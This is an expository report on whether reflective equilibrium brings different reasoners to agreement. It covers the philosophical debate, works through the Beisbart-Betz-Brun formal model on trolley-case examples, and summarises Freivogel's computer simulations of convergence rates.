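# Does reflective equilibrium bring different reasoners to agreement? The evidence from computer simulations

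## Reflective equilibrium and the dispute over convergence

Reflective equilibrium is a method of justification in philosophy. Someone who uses it starts from judgments she already accepts, looks for general principles that would account for them, and revises judgments and principles in light of each other until they fit together. The term also refers to the resulting state. John Rawls coined the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the method has since become dominant in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

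People begin their reflection with different moral judgments, and the method as described doesn't guarantee that they will finish with the same ones. Critics have raised this objection since the first reviews of Rawls's book. For decades, they and the method's defenders argued mostly from what seemed plausible. More recently, a few researchers have written computer programs that carry out the method, which lets them start many artificial reasoners from different positions and measure how far apart they finish.

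### The method, worked through on one example

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the method with a few sentences from the literature on runaway trolleys. A reasoner accepts three judgments. A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed, even to save five hostages from rioters. A bystander at a railway switch may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not shove a fat man into the trolley's path to save the five workmen on the track. These judgments are the reasoner's initial commitments, where a commitment is any sentence about the subject that she currently accepts. She now wants a theory, a small set of principles that would account for her commitments, and she tries the single principle that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

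The principle fits her judgments about the judge and the bridge, but it also implies that the bystander must not turn the switch, and she thinks he may. She can keep the principle and change her mind about the switch, which philosophers call biting the bullet. She can keep all three judgments, drop the principle and look for a subtler one that distinguishes the switch from the bridge. Or she can try a quite different principle and find that she has to give up another judgment, such as the one about the bridge. After each change she checks the fit again, and she stops when theory and commitments agree. When Freivogel ran the example through a computer model, the artificial reasoner kept the principle and changed its judgment about the switch.

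Nelson Goodman had described this back and forth in the 1950s, before it had its name, to explain how anyone could justify a rule of inference in logic. He argued that we check rules and particular inferences against each other. We amend a rule if it would license an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend.

Rawls took the idea into ethics to defend his theory of justice. He derived principles of justice from an imagined contract, which he called the original position, and used reflective equilibrium to decide how to describe that contract. As McPherson reconstructs the argument in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* (2015), the description has to match our judgments about fair procedures and yield principles whose results we can accept. If the results are repugnant, we change the description. Rawls admitted only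 "considered" judgments into this process, meaning those a person makes confidently, when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain from the answer.

A good deal depends on how much the reasoner takes into account. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she matches principles to her initial judgments and makes only minor corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls and Norman Daniels favoured, she considers every principle she might plausibly adopt, the arguments for and against each, and relevant background theories, including scientific ones. Peter Singer, for instance, has argued that we recoil from pushing the man off the bridge because our ancestors evolved amid close-range violence of that kind, whereas killing with a switch has been possible for only a century or two. He has also argued that this history has no moral weight. A reasoner seeking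 a wide equilibrium has to answer that argument, while one seeking a narrow equilibrium need never consider it. If it convinces her, she may give up her judgment about the bridge and lose part of the support for her principle. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete so wide a survey and treated it as an ideal to approach.

### Two ways to end up apart

The older objection concerns where people start. Singer raised it in 1974, and Richard Brandt later put it most bluntly, calling the method little better than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices" (quoted in Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). According to the objection, a reasoner revises her commitments only when something fails to fit, so commitments that already fit one another stay unchanged.

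Suppose a second person considers the same three cases and judges it permissible in each to kill the one and save the five. The principle that killing one to save five is permissible accounts for all her judgments, so she has nothing to revise. She and the first reasoner initially agreed about the switch but disagreed about the judge and the bridge. To keep her own principle, the first reasoner then accepted that killing the one is wrong in the switch case too. Both are now in narrow equilibrium, and they disagree about all three cases.

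Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pressed the worry in 2010 with an uglier starting point. Someone might judge, calmly and with full confidence, that killing at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions concern the circumstances in which a person judges and leave the content of the judgment open, so this conviction would count as considered, and she might still hold it at the end. Kelly and McGrath took such cases to show that the method is too weak as an account of justification. (Whether disagreement alone would have that effect is a further dispute.)

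Beisbart and Brun reply that critics underrate the pressure to revise, which can come from conflicts among a reasoner's own judgments or from background theories. For example, a person drawn to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, may hold a principle and judgments that agree with each other, but she has reason to revise them once she accepts probability theory. The demand for a systematic theory, one that covers many cases with few principles, adds to the pressure because hardly anyone's starting opinions are that orderly. This reply counts against Brandt's "re-shuffling" objection, but it is weaker for the trolley pair, because the two women's principles are equally simple and neither woman need hold a background theory that conflicts with her own principle.

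Even reasoners who start from the same commitments could reach different conclusions, because the method permits more than one revision at many of its steps. Daniel Bonevac argued in 2004 that the order in which a reasoner deals with conflicts can affect her final position. McPherson applies the point to the ideal of wide reflective equilibrium. He imagines a person who receives all the reasonable moral arguments in some order and has to make her judgments coherent. If the order affects the outcome, there may be no single set of beliefs that she would hold in wide reflective equilibrium, only the beliefs she would hold after a particular order.

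As evidence, McPherson cites experiments in which people judged certain pairs of moral thought experiments differently depending on which they considered first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a study in which professional philosophers showed similar effects, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced them. This counts against the expectation that careful thought would remove such effects. But the participants considered only a few cases, and it is hard to know how much of the effect would remain if they surveyed every argument. McPherson also infers from the vast number of possible sequences that they will probably not lead even to a cluster of similar theories. This inference is incomplete because a vast number of sequences could lead to a handful of endpoints, and he does not establish how many endpoints there are.

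Beisbart and Brun accept that the method leaves choices open. Some of these choices arise only because people have limited time and attention. An ideal reasoner could avoid them by exploring every order of revision and keeping the best result. But even she would face others, because the method involves trade-offs, for example between a simple theory and respect for her initial commitments, and two revisions can be equally good. Beisbart and Brun think any account of justification has to accept such ties, and they point to physics, where rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics each do better by some standards and worse by others.

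Folke Tersman has proposed that a reasoner should not begin from a judgment that her peers dispute, which ought to remove some of the differences in starting points that reflection would otherwise preserve. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, note a drawback that Tersman acknowledges: with fewer judgments to build on, more of the later choices lack a determinate answer, and a unique endpoint becomes less likely. Widening the equilibrium also seems to have mixed effects. Daniels hoped that background theories would make moral disagreement more tractable, but they also bring in more arguments, and so more of the sequences that trouble McPherson.

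### What "convergence" might mean

Philosophers now discuss convergence in terms that come from Kelly and McGrath. Intrapersonal convergence means that a reasoner with a given starting point would reach the same endpoint whatever they chose where the method leaves a choice open. Interpersonal convergence means that different reasoners reach the same endpoint. Kelly and McGrath hold that interpersonal convergence requires intrapersonal convergence but is not guaranteed by it.

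Intrapersonal convergence is necessary for interpersonal convergence because, if one set of commitments can lead to either of two endpoints, even two people who share that set may finish apart. They might agree by luck, but the method would not have ensured it. Intrapersonal convergence is not sufficient, because each starting point might reliably lead to a different endpoint. Both trolley reasoners could be perfectly predictable and never agree. Kelly and McGrath grant intrapersonal convergence for the sake of argument and attack interpersonal convergence. Bonevac's and McPherson's arguments threaten intrapersonal convergence itself.

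Both notions concern arrival at exactly the same place, which is a severe standard. Freivogel finds three questions in the literature that the word "convergence" tends to run together:

- Is there a single endpoint?
- Do reasoners end closer together than they began?
- Can anything at all be justified?

Reflection can reduce disagreement without bringing everyone to the same position. Suppose a hundred people with a hundred different moral outlooks reflect and end up in three camps. The number of positions has fallen from a hundred to three, and most pairs of people within a camp have gone from disagreeing to agreeing completely. But we can't tell from the number of camps alone whether the camps are closer together than the original outlooks were.

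Settling the dispute over convergence requires a measure of how close two equilibria are, and critics have seldom offered one. They complain that equilibria may be "different", "radically different" or "conflicting", as if these meant the same thing. In 1993, Tersman distinguished incompatible systems of belief, where one contains a belief that the other implies is false, from systems that merely differ, where one contains a belief that the other lacks. Two people whose views merely differ can combine their commitments without contradiction, because one of them has no opinion on the points where they differ.

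The charge that "anything goes" also has two readings. Sem de Maagt worries that there may be as many endpoints as starting points. Other philosophers have discussed a subtler possibility, that for every belief one equilibrium supports, another supports its denial. This requires very few endpoints. The trolley reasoners reach only two, and these give opposite answers in every case. A method could therefore eliminate nearly all starting positions and still leave every individual question open.

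Rawls asked whether reflection leads everyone to a single endpoint but declined to speculate. Michael DePaul, who is sympathetic to the method, expects wide reflection to bring people closer together but leave a small number of significantly different moral views. His expectation is compatible with there being no single endpoint, so to refute it a critic would have to show that reflection fails to reduce disagreement or that nearly every view survives it.

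### What a simulation can add

Nobody can tell from a loose description of reflective equilibrium how many views survive or how far apart they are. Brun and colleagues blame vague descriptions for the inconclusive state of much of the debate. Freivogel objects that when critics did use formal tools, they borrowed them from general theories of belief change. Bonevac used the logic of belief revision, while Kelly and McGrath drew on work on Bayesian updating, which treats beliefs as probabilities. Neither argument began from a precise account of reflective equilibrium.

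To simulate reflective equilibrium, a programmer must specify what counts as fit between theory and commitments, which revisions a reasoner may make, what happens when two revisions are equally good, and when the process stops. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) does this for one version of the method, and Freivogel used its model for his study. Once the rules are set, their consequences follow whether or not anyone finds them plausible, and a computer can work out far more of them than a person could by hand. Even the four trolley sentences allow 80 starting positions, since a reasoner may accept each sentence, reject it or stay silent on it (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, less the position in which she is silent on all of them).

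If two artificial reasoners follow the rules correctly and finish with different positions, even a single run shows that the rules do not guarantee agreement. Likewise, if two reasoners start with different positions and finish with the same one, the rules do not always preserve disagreement. Frequencies are harder to interpret. If a quarter of all pairs reach the same endpoint, that fraction depends on the rules and on the starting positions and arguments that the programmer supplied, and it might change with different inputs.

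However, only a study of people could show whether they would behave like the program when they reflect. Artificial reasoners do not tire or take offence, and in Freivogel's main experiments the sentences they reflect on have no content, only randomly generated logical relations. The examples are also very small. Freivogel estimates that one published attempt to justify a precautionary principle by reflective equilibrium involves more than a hundred elements, and no computer could search all the positions that so many sentences allow.

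Philosophers can also dispute whether the programmed method is the one they defend. On Rawls's wide conception, the reasoner weighs all reasonable arguments, including arguments about how to reflect. McPherson considers this a defect because the method then takes in disputes about method without settling them. It also means that any version definite enough to run will be narrower than the ideal, so a philosopher who dislikes a result can point to whatever the program omits. Freivogel lists omissions in his own model. For example, his reasoners cannot talk to one another, and they never learn that someone else has reached a different endpoint. But once someone has identified an omission, a programmer can try to add what is missing and see whether the endpoints change.

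## How a simulated reasoner reflects: the Beisbart-Betz-Brun model

The 2021 model that Freivogel used gives an artificial reasoner a fixed subject, a score for how good her current opinions are, and two rules for improving them. Beisbart and colleagues built it mainly to show that a detailed account of reflective equilibrium can be consistent, but its rules also determine which opinions each reasoner ends up with.

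### Sentences, arguments and two kinds of consistency

A subject consists of a pool of sentences and their negations. In Freivogel's trolley example the pool contains the three judgments and the principle from the previous section, in short:

- s1: The judge must not frame the innocent person.
- s2: The bystander may turn the switch.
- s3: The bystander on the bridge must not shove the man.
- s4: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

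Deductively valid arguments connect the sentences. Here there are three, each with s4 as its only premise: s4 entails s1, ¬s2 ("not s2"), and s3. Anyone who rejects one of these conclusions also has to reject s4, so accepting s2 means rejecting s4. The pool and the arguments together form the dialectical structure. It stays the same throughout, so the reasoner can't think of a new principle halfway through or notice an argument she had overlooked.

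This is a model of narrow equilibrium, since it contains only commitments and a theory. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that it can also represent background theories indirectly, if the programmer includes arguments that are valid only given those theories.

The reasoner draws both her commitments and her theory from the pool, and she need not take a position on every sentence. Any sentence can serve as a principle, even a verdict on a single case. A theory's content is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves. For example, the theory {s4} has the content s1, ¬s2, s3 and s4, while the theory {s2} has only s2 and ¬s4.

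Commitments have to be minimally consistent, which means that the reasoner never accepts a sentence together with its negation. A theory has to be fully consistent, which means that there is a way to assign true or false to every sentence in the pool so that all the theory's principles are true and no argument has true premises and a false conclusion. The set {s2, s4} is minimally but not fully consistent, because s4 entails ¬s2. A reasoner may therefore start with commitments that contradict each other in ways she hasn't noticed, as people do, but she can't adopt a contradictory theory to account for them.

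### The score

The achievement function combines three scores, each with its own weight:

Z(C, T | C0) = αA·A(C, T) + αS·S(T) + αF·F(C | C0)

C stands for the current commitments, T for the theory and C0 for the initial commitments. A is account, S is systematicity and F is faithfulness. The weights αA, αS and αF add up to 1, so Z can't exceed 1.

Account measures how closely the commitments match the theory's content. Faithfulness measures how much of the initial commitments survives. Both use the same kind of comparison, sentence by sentence, with these penalties:

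| Result of the comparison for one sentence | Account: commitments against the theory's content | Faithfulness: initial commitments against current ones |
|---|---|---|
| The two sets contradict each other | 1 | 1 |
| The set named first takes a side and the other is silent | 1 | 1 |
| The set named first is silent and the other takes a side | 0.3 | 0 |
| The two sets agree, or both are silent | 0 | 0 |

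The program adds up the penalties, divides by N, squares the result and subtracts it from 1. N is the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one, so N is 4 in the trolley example. If DA and DF are the two sums of penalties, the formulas are:

A(C, T) = 1 − (DA / N)²

F(C | C0) = 1 − (DF / N)²

Because of the 0.3 penalty, the reasoner has a reason to accept what her theory entails even when she had no opinion on it before. Faithfulness does not penalize such additions, but it penalizes dropping an initial commitment as much as reversing it. So when she gives up a judgment that her theory contradicts, she has no reason to merely suspend judgment, and she accepts the opposite.

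Because of the squares, scores fall faster as mismatches grow. With four sentences, a single full penalty lowers account by 0.0625, and a second lowers it by another 0.1875. Beisbart and colleagues intend this effect, but Freivogel and Cacean (2024) remark in the *Introduction* to *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* that nothing motivates choosing a square in particular.

Systematicity depends on the theory alone:

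S(T) = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the theory's content))²

A theory scores higher if it has fewer principles and, when it has more than one, if it entails more. The empty theory scores 0. Any theory with exactly one principle scores a perfect 1, however little it entails, because the numerator is then zero. A theory consisting only of a sweeping moral principle is therefore as systematic as one consisting only of a verdict on a single trolley case, which matters in the example below.

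Philosophers haven't specified how much each of the three scores should count. Beisbart and colleagues consider three possibilities: the method might require particular weights, the right weights might depend on the topic, or each reasoner might choose her own. They note that the last option would make the method look rather arbitrary. It would also give two people with identical initial commitments another way to reach different conclusions. The model also provides no general answer to the old complaint that the method is too conservative, since a reasoner stays closer to her initial commitments the more faithfulness counts.

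Beisbart and colleagues give every commitment the same importance. Their reasoner can't be surer about the bridge than about the switch, although a real person presumably gives up her firmest judgments last. They say such differences would be easy to add, but they left them out to limit the number of adjustable settings.

### The steps, and where they stop

The reasoner alternates between two steps. In a theory step, she holds her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest Z. In a commitment step, she holds the theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest Z. She stops when neither step changes anything, a state called a fixed point. It doesn't matter much which theory she starts with, because she begins with a theory step.

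At each step, the simulated reasoner compares every candidate, which in the trolley example means 62 consistent theories (counting the empty one) or 81 sets of commitments. People don't reflect this way, and Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that Goodman described a more piecemeal process. The exhaustive search does rule out the order effects that worried Bonevac, at least in their original form, because the reasoner never has to decide which of several conflicts to deal with first.

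If several candidates tie for the highest score and the current theory or set of commitments is among them, the reasoner keeps it. Otherwise the program picks one of the tied candidates at random. Because of these random choices, a reasoner may reach different endpoints in different runs from the same start.

A fixed point need not be the best state available. Beisbart and colleagues call a state a global optimum if no other combination of theory and commitments has a higher Z, given where the reasoner began. Freivogel and Cacean compare the possible states to the squares of a chessboard, where the reasoner can see only one row or one column at a time. She stops on a square that is the best in its row and its column, but there may be a better square elsewhere that she could reach only by changing her theory and commitments at the same time.

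Even at a global optimum, the theory and commitments can fail to match fully, because Z weighs account against the other two scores. If faithfulness counts heavily, for instance, the best state may include an old judgment that the theory doesn't entail. Beisbart and colleagues therefore define a stricter target, a global optimum in which the commitments coincide exactly with the theory's content. This report calls this a full equilibrium state. They also define a weaker equilibrium, a global optimum in which the theory and commitments merely don't contradict each other.

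### What the 2021 paper proved and simulated

Every run ends at a fixed point. A reasoner keeps what she has in a tie, so she changes something only if the change raises her score. She can therefore never return to a state she has left, and because there are finitely many states, she must eventually stop. A reasoner who changes anything also ends with a higher score than she started with, although the score measures only the three criteria it combines.

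Beisbart and colleagues also proved that for each global optimum, and hence each full equilibrium state, at least one run leads to it. Their proof starts the reasoner with the commitments that belong to the optimum, so it doesn't show that a reasoner who starts elsewhere will find it. They also proved that every fixed point is a global optimum when account has all the weight or none of it, but left open what more general conditions would guarantee this.

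Beisbart, Betz and Brun ran their simulations on a structure of seven sentences, with weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Sentence 1 entails sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 entails 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4. Sentences 1 and 2 are therefore rival principles, and nobody can consistently hold both.

They tried four sets of initial commitments:

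- One reasoner started with sentences 3, 4 and 5.
- Another held these and also sentence 2, which contradicts 4.
- Another held 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.
- The last held the same five, except that she rejected 6.

Three of the four reasoners were bound to finish in the same full equilibrium state, with sentence 1 as their only principle. The exception was the one who started with sentences 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. So the model can bring different starting points together, and the reasoner who began with a contradiction got rid of it. But all four started with sentences 3, 4 and 5 among their commitments, which sentence 1 entails, and this overlap strongly favored agreement.

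The reasoner who accepted 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 had no reason to prefer one rival principle to the other. There were two global optima, and the choice between them was random. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, she first adopted 2 and 3 as her principles and adjusted her commitments to fit, which meant dropping sentence 4. She then removed 3 from her theory because a single principle was more systematic, and finally stopped accepting it as a commitment too. She gave up two of her five initial judgments, even though all five were consistent with one another.

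Beisbart and colleagues then drew 500 random starting points on the same structure. In 95% of the runs the fixed point was a global optimum, and 75% of these optima were full equilibrium states, so about 71% of all runs ended in full equilibrium. In another 500 runs they kept the four starts above and varied the weights at random. The two figures fell to 88% and 65%, so about 57% of these runs ended in full equilibrium. The process therefore usually finds the best state available, at least on this one small structure with two neat principles already in the pool. These percentages measure how well each reasoner does by her own score, not how often two reasoners agree.

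### Reasoner A: giving up the switch

The trolley example applies the formulas to two reasoners, A and B, who disagree. A starts from {s1, s2, s3}, like the first reasoner in the previous section. The weights are Freivogel's, with 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. He published A's endpoint. The intermediate scores below and everything about B are this report's own calculations from the published formulas.

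A begins by choosing a theory. Her commitments haven't changed yet, so faithfulness is 1 for every candidate. These are the main ones:

| Theory | Content | Account | Systematicity | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {s4} | s1, ¬s2, s3, s4 | 0.8944 | 1 | 0.9419 |
| {s1, s2, s3} | s1, s2, s3, ¬s4 | 0.9944 | 0.7500 | 0.9094 |
| {s1, s2} | s1, s2, ¬s4 | 0.8944 | 0.8889 | 0.9030 |
| {s2, s3} | s2, s3, ¬s4 | 0.8944 | 0.8889 | 0.9030 |
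| {s1, s3} | s1, s3 | 0.9375 | 0.7500 | 0.8781 |
| {s1} | s1 | 0.7500 | 1 | 0.8625 |

In the top row, the theory {s4} contradicts A's judgment about the switch, for a penalty of 1, and includes s4, on which she is silent, for a penalty of 0.3. The penalties add up to 1.3, and 1 − (1.3 / 4)² = 0.894375. Then Z = 0.55 × 0.894375 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.94190625.

She could have used her three judgments as her theory. That theory would fit her commitments almost perfectly, but it would score worse because three principles are less systematic than one.

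A now adjusts her commitments to fit the theory {s4}. If she accepts the theory's whole content, account rises to 1 and faithfulness falls to 0.9375, because she has reversed one initial commitment. Z is then 0.99375. If she accepts s4 but keeps s2, faithfulness stays at 1, account is 0.9375 and Z is only 0.965625.

Both options lose 0.0625, one in faithfulness and the other in account, so the choice depends on which of the two has more weight. Account has more, so A gives up her judgment about the switch. If faithfulness had more weight and the theory were the same, she would have kept that judgment and left the contradiction in place.

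After that, neither step changes anything. A ends with the theory {s4} and the commitments {s1, ¬s2, s3, s4}, which Freivogel identifies as a full equilibrium state. It is also her only global optimum. She can't score a perfect 1 because no single principle in the pool entails all three of her initial judgments, and only {s4} reaches 0.99375.

### Reasoner B: a tie and two endpoints

Reasoner B starts from {s2, ¬s3}. She thinks the bystander may turn the switch and may also shove the man off the bridge, and she has no opinion about the judge. She agrees with A about the switch but disagrees about the bridge. The structure, the weights and the rules are the same as for A.

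B has to choose a theory twice before she settles:

| Theory | Content | Z at the first choice, with commitments {s2, ¬s3} | Z at the second choice, with commitments {s2, ¬s3, ¬s4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {s2, ¬s3} | s2, ¬s3, ¬s4 | 0.9580 | 0.9611 |
| {s2} | s2, ¬s4 | 0.9419 | 0.9656 |
| {¬s3} | ¬s3, ¬s4 | 0.9419 | 0.9656 |
| {¬s4} | ¬s4 | 0.8182 | 0.8625 |
| {s4} | s1, ¬s2, s3, s4 | 0.7676 | 0.6257 |

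At the first choice, she adopts both of her judgments as principles. They entail ¬s4, and accepting it does not reduce faithfulness, so her commitments become {s2, ¬s3, ¬s4}.

This small addition changes which theory is best. Switching from two principles to one raises Z by about 0.039 through systematicity. Before B accepted ¬s4, the switch would also have lowered Z by 0.055 through account. Now it lowers Z by only about 0.034 through account, because the remaining mismatch is smaller and squaring gives small mismatches little weight. A single principle is therefore better for her, but {s2} and {¬s3} tie at 0.965625. Her current theory isn't one of the two, so the program picks between them at random.

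If it picks {s2}, B drops her judgment about the bridge and ends with {s2, ¬s4}. If it picks {¬s3}, she drops her judgment about the switch and ends with {¬s3, ¬s4}. Either way, account and systematicity are 1, faithfulness is 0.9375, and Z is 0.99375. Both endpoints are global optima and full equilibrium states, and she has no others. Intrapersonal convergence fails for B because the same start can lead to either endpoint, even though she follows every rule correctly.

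The two endpoints are consistent with each other. Their union is {s2, ¬s3, ¬s4}, the set of commitments B held midway through the process. She gave up one of two compatible judgments only because a theory with one principle scores higher under the weights, and the one she gave up was chosen at random.

A and B contradicted each other on one sentence at the start, s3, but they contradict each other on two at the end, whichever way B's tie is resolved. If B ends with {s2, ¬s4}, the two sentences are s2 and s4. Both reasoners accepted s2 at first, but A reversed her judgment about the switch because of a principle that B rejects, while B kept the original judgment and made it her whole theory. Their dispute about the bridge has disappeared because B no longer has an opinion on it. If B ends with {¬s3, ¬s4}, they still disagree about the bridge and now also disagree about s4. A and B have the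 same score in either case, so the achievement function gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### A principle missing from the pool

B's final theory is hard to take seriously as a theory because it consists of one verdict on one case and explains nothing about the others. The systematicity formula allows this because it gives any one-sentence theory a perfect score. The pool of sentences also puts her at a disadvantage, since it contains a principle that supports A's verdicts about the judge and the bridge but none that supports hers.

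Suppose the programmer adds a fifth sentence, s5, the rival principle from the previous section that a person may kill one to save five. It entails ¬s1, s2 and ¬s3. Under the same weights, A still adopts {s4} and now also rejects s5. B immediately adopts {s5}, which scores 0.9822, compared with 0.9591 for her two separate judgments. She keeps both of her initial commitments and accepts everything else that s5 entails, including that the judge may frame an innocent person, on which she previously had no opinion. Her Z is now 1, the maximum. The tie has disappeared, so she has only one possible endpoint.

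The new sentence thus restores intrapersonal convergence for B and makes her disagree with A on all five sentences. A accepts s1, s3 and s4 and rejects s2 and s5, while B does the opposite. The women's initial commitments and the weights did not change.

Beisbart and colleagues expect the programmer to choose the pool with care. They point out, for instance, that the programmer can exclude complicated principles so that the reasoner can't adopt them. This reasonably answers the complaint that the model measures simplicity crudely, but it leaves much to the programmer's judgment. In this example, one additional principle determines both whether B has a single endpoint and how far from A she finishes.

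## Thousands of reasoners who reflect alone: Freivogel's study

Reasoners A and B finished further apart than they began, but a single example can't show how often that happens. To find out, Freivogel ran the Beisbart-Betz-Brun model on thousands of randomly generated subjects, in two large batches of simulations that he calls ensembles. In the first ensemble, two reasoners consider the same subject from different starting points, and he compares their endpoints. In the second, he starts a reasoner from every possible position on a subject and counts the positions that remain at the end.

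### Random subjects

Each subject is a dialectical structure with seven sentences without content. Five to eight random arguments, each with one or two premises and a conclusion, link these sentences. Freivogel required that the arguments of a structure be jointly satisfiable, that no argument repeat its conclusion among its premises, and that no two arguments draw different conclusions from the same premises.

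Because of the last requirement, these subjects differ from the trolley example, where s4 is the only premise of three arguments with three different conclusions. A sentence in a random structure can still entail several others, but only through chains of arguments or by reversing an argument (if s4 entails s1, rejecting s1 means rejecting s4). Sweeping principles are therefore probably rarer in these structures than in moral philosophy, where people propose principles because they settle many cases at once.

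For the first ensemble, Freivogel generated 13,000 structures and gave each two random sets of initial commitments, which makes 26,000 starts. Every set contains at least three sentences. Purely random pairs of sets would mostly differ on a moderate number of sentences, so he spread that number evenly. As a result, the ensemble includes more pairs that are very similar or nearly opposite than chance would produce.

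The weights were the ones used above for A and B. Freivogel's doctoral dissertation, *Virtuously Circular* (2023), describes how he chose them. He tried 276 combinations and looked for those under which reasoners often reach a full equilibrium state. The most important factor was whether account outweighed faithfulness. On ten random structures, when it did, an average of 74% of the fixed points that were global optima were also full equilibrium states, compared with 13% otherwise. So he tuned the weights to help reasoners succeed by the model's own standard, not to produce agreement. Still, his figures describe reasoners who would usually rather give up an old judgment than leave a gap between their judgments and their theory.

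Freivogel counts only endpoints that are full equilibrium states. Disagreement can fairly be held against the method only if it is between reasoners who have reached full equilibrium, since those who stop short still have room for improvement. The restriction also lets him compare two reasoners by their commitments alone, because in full equilibrium each reasoner's commitments match her theory exactly.

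### How often two reasoners share an endpoint

Of the 26,000 starts, 13,621 (52.4%) led to at least one full equilibrium state, and 10,440 of these (76.6%) led to exactly one. When intrapersonal convergence fails, it does so because of ties like the one reasoner B faced. The program follows every branch after a tie, so it finds all the endpoints a start can lead to, including those a single random run would miss.

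The figure of 76.6% is probably too favorable to the model. In his dissertation, Freivogel also ran 500 random starts on the seven-sentence structure from the 2021 paper, with that paper's weights. Some starts led to several fixed points, and the best of these were full equilibrium states significantly less often than the fixed points of starts that led to only one. If the random structures behave similarly, a count that leaves out starts without a full equilibrium state leaves out a disproportionate number of starts with ties.

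To study interpersonal convergence, Freivogel looked at the 2,444 pairs in which each start leads to exactly one full equilibrium state. In 648 of them, the two reasoners reach the same one. He calls this rate, roughly a quarter, respectable for random starts on random subjects. But the same 648 pairs make up a much smaller share of larger groups:

| Pairs in the group | Number of pairs | Share in which both have the same single endpoint |
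|---|---|---|
| Both starts lead to exactly one full equilibrium state | 2,444 | 26.5% |
| Both starts lead to at least one | 3,940 | 16.4% |
| All pairs | 13,000 | 5.0% |

The relevant percentage depends on the question. Kelly and McGrath asked whether people who use the method well will agree. For that question, it makes sense to exclude reasoners who never reach full equilibrium. Excluding those with several full equilibrium states is harder to defend, since they have used the method equally well. Someone who wonders whether reflection will end a particular disagreement needs the last figure, because she can't know beforehand whether she and her opponent will reach full equilibrium. In the model, two starts picked from this ensemble are guaranteed a common full equilibrium state about one time in twenty.

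The 5% figure is a lower bound on agreement. Two reasoners who could each reach several endpoints may share one and both arrive there by chance. Others may stop at the same fixed point without reaching full equilibrium, and Freivogel's count excludes them.

We can roughly check whether 26.5% is more than coincidence. In the second ensemble, a typical structure has 22 full equilibrium endpoints, so two reasoners who picked endpoints at random would match 4.5% of the time. The true rate of coincidence is higher because far more starts lead to some endpoints than to others, but it would have to be several times higher to account for all of the agreement.

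Freivogel expects the rate to fall if more than two reasoners have to agree, and also for subjects of realistic size, which offer many more opportunities for ties. Later tests by Freivogel and Cacean give a further reason not to apply these percentages to other subjects, because the model's behaviour depended crucially on the size of the sentence pool and on the weights. They declined to draw general conclusions about its performance.

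### Compatible positions and similar positions

A shared endpoint is the strictest form of agreement, so Freivogel also measured two looser forms, based on Tersman's distinction between views that contradict each other and views that merely differ.

Two positions are compatible if all their sentences taken together are consistent. Compatibility has no degrees, so a single conflict is enough to make them incompatible.

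Similarity does have degrees. It compares two positions P and Q sentence by sentence:

similarity(P, Q) = 1 − D(P, Q) / 2n

n is the number of sentences in the pool, counted as before, and D is a sum of penalties, known as a weighted Hamming distance. A sentence adds 2 to D if one reasoner accepts it and the other rejects it. It adds 1 if one accepts or rejects it and the other is silent, and nothing if they agree or are both silent. The score runs from 0, when the two contradict each other on every sentence, to 1, when their positions are identical.

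For reasoners A and B of the trolley example, the penalties work out as follows, supposing that B's tie leaves her with her judgment about the switch:

| Sentence | A and B at the start | Penalty | A and B at the end | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (judge) | A accepts, B is silent | 1 | A accepts, B is silent | 1 |
| s2 (switch) | Both accept | 0 | A rejects, B accepts | 2 |
| s3 (bridge) | A accepts, B rejects | 2 | A accepts, B is silent | 1 |
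| s4 (principle) | Both are silent | 0 | A accepts, B rejects | 2 |
| Sum | | 3 | | 6 |

Their similarity falls from 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 to 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. If B keeps her judgment about the bridge instead, the penalties fall on different sentences but again add up to 6. The two women are incompatible at the start and at the end. With the rival principle s5 in the pool, their similarity falls from 0.7 to 0.

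B's own two possible endpoints, {s2, ¬s4} and {¬s3, ¬s4}, are compatible and have a similarity of 0.75. So a failure of intrapersonal convergence can be mild. B keeps either s2 or ¬s3 depending on how the tie is broken, but neither judgment contradicts what she would have believed otherwise.

Two reasoners can also become compatible without becoming more similar. Suppose B's opponent holds only s3, that the bystander on the bridge must not shove the man. This opponent has nothing to revise, because {s3} is also a perfect theory of her one commitment. She and B contradict each other at the start. If B's tie is randomly broken in favor of {s2, ¬s4}, they become compatible, because B no longer has a view about the bridge. If B ends up with {¬s3, ¬s4} instead, they stay incompatible. Their similarity is 0.625 at the start and at either endpoint.

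### What reflection did to disagreement

Freivogel applied both measures to the 3,940 pairs in which each start leads to at least one full equilibrium state. He paired every endpoint of one start with every endpoint of the other, which gave 7,368 pairs of endpoints. If one reasoner has three endpoints and the other has four, the pair therefore counts twelve times.

| | At the start | At the end |
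|---|---|---|
| Compatible pairs | 7% (517) | 31% (2,260) |
| Mean similarity | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Of the pairs that started out incompatible, 27% (roughly 1,830) became compatible. Of those that started out compatible, 17% (about 90) became incompatible. Reflection in the model removes contradictions between reasoners far more often than it creates them, but few pairs were compatible to begin with, so few could become incompatible. More than two thirds of the pairs still contradict each other at the end.

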